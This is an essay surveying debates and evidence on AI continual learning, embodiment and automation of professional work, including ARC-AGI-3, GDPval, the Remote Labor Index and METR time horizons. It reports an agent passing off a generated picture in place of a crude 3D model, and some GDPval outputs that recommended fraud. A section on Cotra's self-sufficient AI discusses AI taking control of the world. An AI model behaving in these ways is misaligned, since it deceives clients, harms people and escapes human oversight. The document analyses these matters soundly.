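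Byrnes argues that a language model can't acquire continual learning by imitating people who have it. His examples of real continual learning are AlphaZero playing a million games against itself and a person spending twenty years in a career. Both change internally as they learn, and each new idea makes others possible. He imagines training a transformer to predict the moves of a game-playing network while that network learns from scratch. Once the transformer's weights are frozen, it can continue the imitation only by reproducing everything the game-playing network achieves by changing its own weights over millions of steps. Byrnes considers this hopeless in practice.

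Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but developers normally stop it before release. Byrnes believes that no modification of this later training will produce real continual learning, though he gives no argument for this.

Byrnes also doubts that notes are enough. Suppose a developer removed linear algebra, and everything that builds on it, from a model's training data, then put textbooks on the subject into its context window. He predicts that the model would fail at tricky problems the books don't answer. Its weights would contain none of the concepts, so it would have to make sense of the whole subject again for every token it wrote.

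Critics reply that a model can write explanations for itself and build on them, and that reinforcement learning could reward it for writing useful ones. They also question whether automating AI research requires learning anything as new as linear algebra once was. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment. His prediction concerns only what a model can learn between training runs, so even if it is right, a company can still retrain the model.

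### How developers can work around slow learning

Greenblatt, in his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, treats the gap between people and models as a matter of degree. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but he sees progress on both. He also thought that in mid-2025 other weaknesses were the bottleneck for most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, models usually failed because they were confused or bad at acting as agents.

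Slow learning also matters less when every copy of a model can use what it learns, because a developer can provide far more practice for a skill that only has to be trained once. Patel accepts that copying is a huge advantage. Once models can learn on the job, he expects them to combine what all their copies learn, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world.

Until then, developers can retrain often. Kokotajlo points out that in *AI 2027* developers add a training run every week, and later every day, using more and more data from real work. He calls the early version a "janky unprincipled solution", which more elegant methods later replace. He gave even odds that models would have flexible online learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate.

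Frequent retraining works best for skills that many customers share. It is harder to use for teaching a model one firm's private habits, because the developer would need to maintain a separate version of the model for that firm. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies the cost and technical difficulty of updating models frequently, or differently for different users, as a practical limit on combining existing methods.

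### What it costs to teach a skill

Suppose teaching a model a skill costs $10 million, including practice tasks, experts and computing power. The cost is $100 per copy if 100,000 copies use the skill, but if only one firm needs it, that firm pays the full $10 million. The table also shows the cost per copy if better sample efficiency reduced the total to $100,000.

| Copies that use the skill | Training costs $10 million | Training costs $100,000 |
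|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100 | $1 |
| 500 | $20,000 | $200 |
| 5 | $2 million | $20,000 |
| 1 | $10 million | $100,000 |

Now suppose that teaching a new employee the same skill takes three months and costs the employer $20,000. If training the model costs $10 million, it is cheaper than training people only when more than 500 people would otherwise have to learn the skill. If training the model costs $100,000, it is cheaper for any number above five. These figures are invented and leave out wages and running costs after training, but they show why Patel and Greenblatt disagree about small tasks. Greenblatt thinks a little fine-tuning would handle the podcast chores, which implies that training would cost little enough to be worthwhile for a single customer.

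The total also rises if the skill goes out of date. An employee can learn a new procedure from a memo, but a firm whose model can't do this well has to pay for more training. For some work, no amount of spending can provide enough practice. A company that goes through a merger once a decade can't give a model thousands of real attempts, and a simulation helps only if somebody knows how the other side would behave.

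Sample inefficiency therefore matters little in programming, standard bookkeeping and the use of popular software, because many firms need the same skills and a model can practise quickly. It matters more in work such as preparing slides by one laboratory's methods, looking after a particular client or running new kinds of experiments that take months, because few others need the same skills or because experience comes too slowly.

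*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduced the puzzle games of that name, gives a similar account. It is expensive to collect the knowledge and build the automatic checks that a model needs for each field, so the foundation expects companies to first automate the fields where the investment pays off.

### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

ARC-AGI-3 tests how much experience a model needs to master something unfamiliar, whereas most benchmarks test what it can already do. It consists of games, each shown as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To keep the games different, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them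 while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

For each level, let *h* be the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and let *a* be the number the AI takes. If the AI completes the level but needs more actions than *h*, its share of the credit is

(*h*/*a*)²

According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an AI that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% of the credit. One that needs ten times as many gets 1%, and one that doesn't complete a level gets no credit for it. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, so the score measures how much experience the AI needed, not how much computation. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels carry more weight, and the overall score is the average over all games. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for official tests and 55 private ones for competitions.

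An ordinary person would score less than 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from official logs that the average human tester scored 48%. This is compatible with the finding that people can solve every game, because many testers take more actions than the median or fail to finish.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

In March 2026 the best AI score was about 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. These scores are reasonably comparable because all three come from the standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to connect every model to the games.

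OpenAI objected in July that this harness made its models forget. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, and once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, it also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations, a method called compaction. On the public games, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

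OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a large effect too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter", a harness that also preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction, so the score reflects both the model and its developer's memory features. With the standard harness, every model selects what to keep in its visible notes. The 37-point difference is between two sets of tests on the same model, so it does not show progress over time.

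TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that widespread coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness.

The comparison also provides evidence on whether notes can replace memory. Astra did well with visible notes alone, and for some games it invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. But its notes evidently left out a lot that the hidden reasoning preserved. Patel had complained that compaction lost the reasons behind earlier decisions. In these games, compaction worked much better than deleting old messages, though the games are simple enough that a short summary may hold most of what matters.

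### What Astra's efficiency shows

Astra also needed less practice than people. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline came from tests with about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for puzzle skill. Before the launch, the foundation had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it could solve the games. The claim that language-model systems need far more examples than people is out of date for this kind of task.

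However, Astra used a lot of computation to make up for having so little practice. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Greenblatt had suggested in 2025 that efficient learning might require a lot of computation. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while AI training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. He reasoned that if models could learn as efficiently as the best people while using no more computation than a brain, developers would already have enough computing power for vastly superhuman AI.

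Practice on similar puzzles before the test may also explain some of Astra's success. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks models had such practice for its earlier benchmarks. While solving a puzzle from one of those benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct code for the colours, even though the prompt contained neither the code nor the benchmark's name. Developers can generate millions of similar tasks and train a model on its successful solutions. If OpenAI did something like this with puzzle games, Astra needed few actions in each new game only after taking many in earlier ones. People also bring years of experience with objects and games to the test, so earlier practice wouldn't make the result meaningless.

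A model can also look like a fast learner in programming when it is relying on what it learned, inefficiently, from a huge amount of code in training. Byrnes estimates that a person would have to read day and night for 100 years to get through the two billion lines of code in one older training dataset, and he thinks current models see far more. In his view, someone who had read that much could do an eight-hour programming task by recombining familiar ideas, without learning anything new.

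ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The ARC Prize games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a person can finish one in about 20 minutes.

### Progress on learning that lasts

The games also don't test whether a model gets better at its job over six months, because each one ends long before that. The oldest known obstacle to this kind of learning is catastrophic interference, in which a neural network trained on a new task becomes much worse at earlier ones. Researchers later found that earlier training can also make a network less able to learn new tasks. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, large pretrained models suffer much less from both problems. Otherwise developers couldn't train them in several stages on very different data.

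Models are weaker at cumulative learning, in which earlier lessons make later ones easier. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may improve her understanding of the old ones. Language models can't always learn a whole new field as efficiently as their enormous training might suggest.

Researchers are trying several ways to help models retain what they learn on the job. A model can save notes and retrieve them later, or draw conclusions from new material and then train on those conclusions. In context distillation, developers train a model to respond as it did with a document in its context window, but without the document, which moves some of what it learned into its weights. But a model can't read an unlimited number of notes, and developers can't retrain it on every session.

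The essay leaves open whether a combination of these methods will be enough once it becomes cheaper. If it isn't, researchers may have to remove the sharp boundary between a model's context and its weights. Human brains have no such boundary, since changes in the connections between neurons can last from milliseconds to a lifetime.

Researchers still have few good measurements of this ability. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, complains that people at AI conferences talk about how smart agents are but not about how much they learn, and he is helping to develop benchmarks that measure learning. On the Continual Learning Exam, Claude Opus 5 improved by six percentage points between its first trial and its second, far less than Patel expects of a new editor.

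### Unnecessary, or on the way

Astra scored well on ARC-AGI-3 because it learned unfamiliar games quickly. Its result is evidence that language-model systems are becoming efficient learners, at least within a session, and doesn't support the view that efficient learning is unnecessary for transformative AI.

There is evidence that some work doesn't require lasting learning. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code even though its weights don't change between one release and the next. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* makes a similar point about mathematics, where language models seem to have reached new insights even though a mathematician might learn a new field more efficiently.

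Neither conclusion has much support for work that depends on one firm's clients, equipment or habits. Patel's objection is still strong for such work, because mastering a strange game in one session is very different from improving at a particular job over six months. If developers soon solve long-term learning on the job too, Patel will have been right that this work required human-like learning and will only have overestimated how long machines would take to acquire it.

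## Physical work and the need for a body

Some people who say that AI needs a body mean that intelligence can only develop in something that acts on the physical world. Others mean that many tasks, such as preparing laboratory slides, need hands, however clever the machine. A third claim is that hands-on practice at such tasks teaches people things that nobody has written down, so a machine trained on text will lack this "tacit knowledge".

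The claim about how intelligence develops has little bearing on economic effects. Claude has no body, yet it writes most of Anthropic's code. If lacking a body stops a machine from doing some other task, people can observe that failure without a theory of how minds form. The need for hands and tacit knowledge matters more, because it helps determine which tasks stay with people.

### How much work is physical

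Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay better than average and account for 46% of wages. Poorer countries have a smaller share of such jobs. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman see the 37% as an upper limit.

Few jobs consist only of remote work, however. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett had GPT-4o label the tasks in a large US database of occupations. It classed 34% of tasks as remote, but the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey* found that telework was available to just 14.7% of US civilian workers in 2025, though that figure also reflects what employers allow. About 36% of workers had jobs that required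 medium to very heavy physical strength.

Work that people can't do remotely isn't always manual. A teacher has to be in the classroom but spends most of the lesson talking. This helps explain why Barnett's method classes two-thirds of tasks as non-remote, while McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* estimates that only about 35% of US work hours require physical abilities.

Barnett calculated how US GDP would change if AI did all remote tasks and the supply of remote workers grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000. In his pessimistic case, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and half of the displaced workers moving to other tasks, GDP roughly doubles. The weak-link formula gives nearly the same answer, a factor of 1.9. If the elasticity were 0.3 and nobody moved, the gain would be only about 20%. Barnett thinks GDP is more likely to grow more than tenfold, but that requires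 a very high elasticity, which his critics dispute. Dingel and Neiman themselves warned, in an article for CEPR, a network of economists, that home-based and on-site jobs probably depend on each other.

### Moravec's paradox in a growth model

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described what people now call Moravec's paradox. Perception, movement and handling objects feel effortless to people but can take enormous amounts of computation, while mathematics and logic feel hard but take relatively little. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, says that dancing is fairly easy for today's robots because it is "just physics", but picking something up without crushing it is hard.

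A shortage of data may be part of the reason. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, summarised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a human hand feels. If he is right, robots can't learn touch the way language models learned writing, from a huge stock of recorded human behaviour. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars make up for the limits of cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

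Economists have also examined what physical work would mean for long-run growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models the amount of each type of work as

X = L + Q/α

Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every type of work using a finite amount of computing power for each unit of human labour replaced. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit. Machines then take over all "bottleneck" work, which is work that has to expand for growth to continue, such as producing energy. People can still earn wages, because employing them saves computing power, but their share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo explicitly assumes that computers can control machines to do physical work.

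Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, a short preprint, drops this assumption. In Bara's version, α is infinite for at least one essential physical task, so no amount of computing power can replace the people who do it. Output is

Y = A · C^(1−β) · P^β

where C is cognitive work, P is physical work, A is general productivity and β is the weight of physical work. As computing power grows, labour's share of income settles at β instead of falling to zero.

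In this model, output can keep growing even if human labour is still needed. Suppose β is one half, computing power grows by 20% a year, and the physical workforce neither grows nor becomes more productive. Output still grows by 10% a year, because the formula implies an elasticity of exactly 1. With an elasticity below 1, the same workforce would cap output. Whether physical work prevents a transformation therefore depends on the elasticity as well as on whether some tasks still require people.

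Bara's result relies on α being infinite. As Bara acknowledges, if a robot could do the task at any finite cost, enough growth in computing power would eventually make the robot worth using, and labour's share would again fall to zero. The proof also assumes that people do all physical work if even one physical task can't be automated. If robots did everything else, people would keep only the income from that task, which might be small.

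Bara also gives a numerical example in which machines take 92 years to automate physical work, but the example appears to treat an estimate of the world's computing power per second as the total for a year. Correcting that alone would cut the 92 years to about six. The example also assumes a workforce of only half a million people, so neither number is a useful forecast.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, that unlimited growth may not require machines to do every task. It would be enough to automate a set of tasks whose expansion could by itself keep output growing. But they warn that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth, and that a machine able to do a task may cost far more than a person. They cite a study of computer vision which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of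 automation halved every year.

### What robots can do

McKinsey Global Institute estimated in November 2025 that existing technology could in theory do the physical work in 13% of US work hours, and that another 22% of hours involve physical work it could not do. These are generous estimates of what robots can do, because they include machines that developers have only demonstrated in a laboratory. "Robot" here means any machine that does physical work.

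Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, roughly estimate that robots in electronics factories can do around 95% of handling tasks involving rigid parts, but only 30% to 50% of tasks such as fitting flexible cables and tight connectors. Fang and Tao are affiliated with a robotics company, so they have an interest in the technology's prospects. Even so, they note that a modern car plant with 1,000 robots still employs 3,000 to 5,000 people.

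Reliability is another obstacle. If each of the 50 stations on a production line works correctly 99% of the time, the line completes a cycle without a failure only about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per station, this rises to 95%. A robot that rarely fails in a demonstration may therefore still need people nearby all day.

There is less evidence about humanoid robots, which manufacturers hope will do many different jobs. Ajeya Cotra believes companies are producing thousands or tens of thousands of them, but she says they are not very useful yet. She suspects the main problem is their software. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more useful. Lee is more concerned about the hardware. He doubts that robot hands are anywhere near as capable as human ones, and points out that a human body can work for decades, while a robot that wears out an elbow motor every week would be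 uneconomic.

Lee bases his caution partly on Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that carry lunches along pavements. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and he expected them to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still uncommon. He suspects that maintenance costs and thin profit margins held them back. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first humanoid with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or more that are affordable and easy to repair.

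Neither Cotra nor Lee gives measurements of what humanoids can do. Cotra would like to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies are making. Lee expects most automation to come from cheaper specialised machines, with a person who carries parts to them and fixes them when they break.

### A trial of AI advice in the laboratory

If robots aren't ready, AI could guide people through the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers were concerned about misuse, so they chose tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in the summer of 2025 and had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The researchers randomly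 assigned them to use either the internet without language models, or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The completion rate was 5.2% in the group with AI and 6.6% in the group without it, a difference of one person. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also got further through the individual steps of most tasks. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

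Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn skills such as sterile technique more easily from a demonstration than from text. This supports the claim that text leaves out some practical knowledge, but also suggests that video can convey part of it.

Tacit knowledge does not explain all the results. The researchers had expected cell culture to be especially difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for that task. These are planning mistakes, which a newer model might avoid.

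The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. So few people finished the core tasks that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. It tested novices using models from mid-2025, and experienced technicians might have been better at spotting bad advice. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded a picture, so the models advised them without images of their work.

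### Cotra's self-sufficient AI

The most demanding test of whether AI needs people for physical work is whether it could survive without them. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power supply, factories and robots they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. This goes beyond her milestone of adequacy in AI production, because the population also has to keep growing. The AIs would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make new chips, and eventually find substitutes for materials that ran out. Having the necessary abilities wouldn't be enough if people still ran the power stations, because the robots to replace those people might not exist.

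Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. She thinks self-sufficiency could come within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

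Lee and Cotra disagree partly about tacit knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable. She also expects future AI to be able to read the textbooks, try things badly at first and learn quickly from its mistakes.

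One of Cotra's two replies, training machines on each task in advance, does not require human-like learning, but somebody has to find the training worth paying for. Collier pointed out that chip production relies on thousands of components from industries where the incentive to do this is weaker. For these industries, Cotra instead expects general-purpose robots that can handle unfamiliar tasks. Her forecast therefore depends partly on machines acquiring a kind of learning that is part of human-like generality.

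Lee also objects that the remaining work would be spread across many places. Even if robots did 99% of a job, somebody would have to be at a particular mine in Chile, or in a crawl space with a broken cable, to do the last 1%. He thinks this would take far more than the few thousand people Cotra considers plausible. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes.

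### Whether transformation has to wait for robots

AI could transform society long before it stopped needing people to do some of the work. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. He thinks this might be possible a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything people can, but he doubts that people would tolerate it.

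The economic case is less clear. If the doubling of GDP in Barnett's pessimistic estimate took ten years, growth would average about 7% a year, several times the usual US rate. But the doubling would happen only once, and further growth would depend on expanding physical work. Physical work could expand without humanoid robots if AI designed better specialised machines or made manual workers more productive. In the weak-link model, once cognitive work is unlimited, making every other input 40% more productive would raise total output by 40%.

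## How AI performs on professional work in tests and trials

Estimates of how much the economy would grow if cognitive work became unlimited assume that machines can do this work without people. Most studies of professional work measure something weaker, either whether AI could help with a task (exposure) or how much it helps the people doing it (assistance). Only a few come close to measuring whether AI can automate the task completely (substitution). A tool that halves the time an accountant spends on every tax return might still be unable to finish a single return alone.

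### Exposure scores

The best-known exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), which counted a task as exposed if a language-model tool could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang et al., 2026), the paper estimated that 80% of US workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and that 19% had at least half exposed. To produce these figures, people and a language model read task descriptions and judged what a tool could do, without anyone doing the tasks with AI.

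Such judgements depend heavily on the rater. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and co-authors in which three newer models applied the same scoring rules, yet average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. Their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work, where unwritten knowledge and relationships are very important.

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, rate assistance and substitution separately. They split about 19,000 tasks into 99,000 smaller ones, such as gathering a client's documents or authorising a tax return. Three language models then estimated the percentage of a task's time that AI could save (A), the percentage of the task that AI could complete to a professional standard without a person (B), and the percentage on which people keep an advantage (C), for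 instance because the law requires a human signature. The exposure score is

E = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

The average score across occupations rose from 27 for early chatbots to 45 for AI agents. B rose most with the arrival of agents. Because the score combines assistance and substitution, a score of 45 doesn't mean that AI can do 45% of the work. For example, a task with A = 80, B = 0 and C = 50 scores 43, and so does one with A = 50, B = 50 and C = 70, although AI can complete half of the second task alone and none of the first.

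Workers' judgments of what AI actually produces give firmer evidence. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI improved gradually on many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. They included only tasks that a language model could plausibly address, so their results don't show how much of all work AI can do.

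### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can produce a finished piece of work as good as a professional's. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. These are the occupations with the highest total pay in each sector among those whose tasks are at least 60% digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment from a price list. A task takes a person about seven hours on average.

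For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a human professional's. They weren't told which was which, but could sometimes guess because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. At the launch in autumn 2025, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. Developers have since released stronger models.

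These percentages overstate how much time a firm would save. Suppose an expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task personally if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) · H

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, w is the model's success rate and H is the time a person needs without AI. Patwardhan and colleagues put H at 404 minutes and R at 109. GPT-5 produced its drafts about 90 times as fast as a person and succeeded 39% of the time, so the expected time was about 360 minutes. The expert would be only 1.12 times as fast as before. With the older GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been slower than without AI.

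With the same review and drafting times, a 74% success rate would make the expert about 1.85 times as fast, and a 100% success rate about 3.6 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because reviewers would probably speed up with practice and the calculation doesn't include the time needed to review people's work. But it also doesn't include the harm from serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing submissions as catastrophic, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

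### Matching experts without replacing them

In GDPval, somebody has done part of the job before the model starts, because the prompt describes what to produce and the model has every file it needs. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried prompts less than half as long, which left out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, largely because it had trouble working out the missing context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people.

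Real work also changes while someone is doing it. A client reads a draft and realises they wanted something else, or a manager mentions a company policy that nobody wrote down. Brand and Burnham therefore think even near-perfect scores on such benchmarks would not mean AI could replace whole professions. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers with coding agents already do.

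An Epoch AI researcher tested this on the job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes attempts in February to hand over three tasks, with 30 to 60 minutes spent on each:

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from data that the researcher supplied. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, it still had so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again.
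- ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack but invented the footnotes.

The researcher would not have used any of the results. For each task, the researcher gave AI a 5% or 10% chance of succeeding on the first try by the end of 2026, and even odds by some point between late 2027 and early 2029. These forecasts are one person's guesses after a short trial with models that have since been replaced, and the researcher deliberately chose tasks that would be hard for AI.

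The researcher does not expect to lose their job even once AI can do all three tasks. If Claude became better at preparing podcast questions, for example, the researcher would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. It is hard to predict how often work can shift this way, because people often don't notice a bottleneck until they reach it. Forecasters who consider only a job's most visible task will probably predict automation too early.

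### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance projects are a fairer test of whether AI can substitute for a worker, because a freelancer often works from a written brief and has little other contact with the client's company. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 such projects for *Remote Labor Index*, mostly by paying freelancers on Upwork for samples of past work. Each project includes the brief, the client's files and the finished human product. One project is a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another is a musical arrangement of "Singing in the Rain".

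Three judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if most of them think that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does. The judges agreed 94% of the time at launch, but agreement was easier because almost every submission was a clear failure.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly projects that freelancers had already completed |
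| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical products | Reports, spreadsheets and presentations | Designs, animations, 3D models and audio |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (autumn 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| Later top score | 74% (February 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

An agent called Manus earned the launch score of 2.5%. Agents submitted corrupted files, drew childlike pictures and made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. On the 10 November leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

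The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months, which fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. But the score can double only once more before passing 100%, and better models explain only part of the rise. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had only an hour per project and little relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and could improve their work using criticism from a second agent. The launch score therefore probably understated what the models of 2025 could do.

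Cost also affects whether clients would switch to AI. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If an agent spent that much on every attempt and succeeded 41.3% of the time, each acceptable result would cost about $363, excluding the cost of checking. Projects in the index had a median cost of $200 and an average of $633, so at that price AI would be worthwhile mainly for the more expensive projects.

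Checking can be difficult too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its ratings of earlier models matched those of human judges. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, but people accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, while its 3D model was crude. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work. Noticing the problem required opening the 3D file, which takes skill with professional software that many agents lack.

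The index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that requires contact with clients or a team, so 41.3% is not the share of all remote work that AI can do. It also does not test whether an agent improves over months with the same client, which Patel considers most important. Still, the score is strong evidence that systems without lasting on-the-job learning can do a substantial amount of skilled work that people used to be paid for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all current remote work, and had not merely practised for the test, would probably have many of the general cognitive skills of humans and so could learn new jobs as they appeared. If they are right, AI would need much of the generality of humans to automate all remote work, but not to automate some of it.

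### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures how long a task can be before a model usually fails at it. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is 50%. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works, so a model may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

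Firms usually need a model to succeed more than half the time. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/k). If k is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR's actual 80% horizons are also several times shorter than its 50% horizons. A model can therefore do long tasks and still need supervision on much shorter ones, especially if its mistakes are expensive or hard to notice.

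METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks take a skilled person that long, so once a model solves most of them, the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve. Harder tasks would help, but METR would have to find or design projects that take days or weeks and establish how long skilled people take to complete them.

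The horizon also varies greatly with the type of work. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures. At 100 times shorter, a five-hour horizon becomes three minutes. This difference helps explain why Claude Code could build a working website while ChatGPT Atlas failed to copy footnotes.

The time-horizon method does not apply to some work. In GDPval, models did best on tasks that took people less than two hours, and worse as tasks got longer. But in the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as human working time rose. Agents completed some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A long time horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how soon AI will be able to do longer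 projects in other professions.

### The rewrite of Bun

AI agents supervised by one engineer rewrote Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript code, in 11 days. The project involved 535,496 lines of code and would take a person far longer than 16 hours, the most human work that METR can reliably measure with its tasks. However, the project was unusually well suited to AI.

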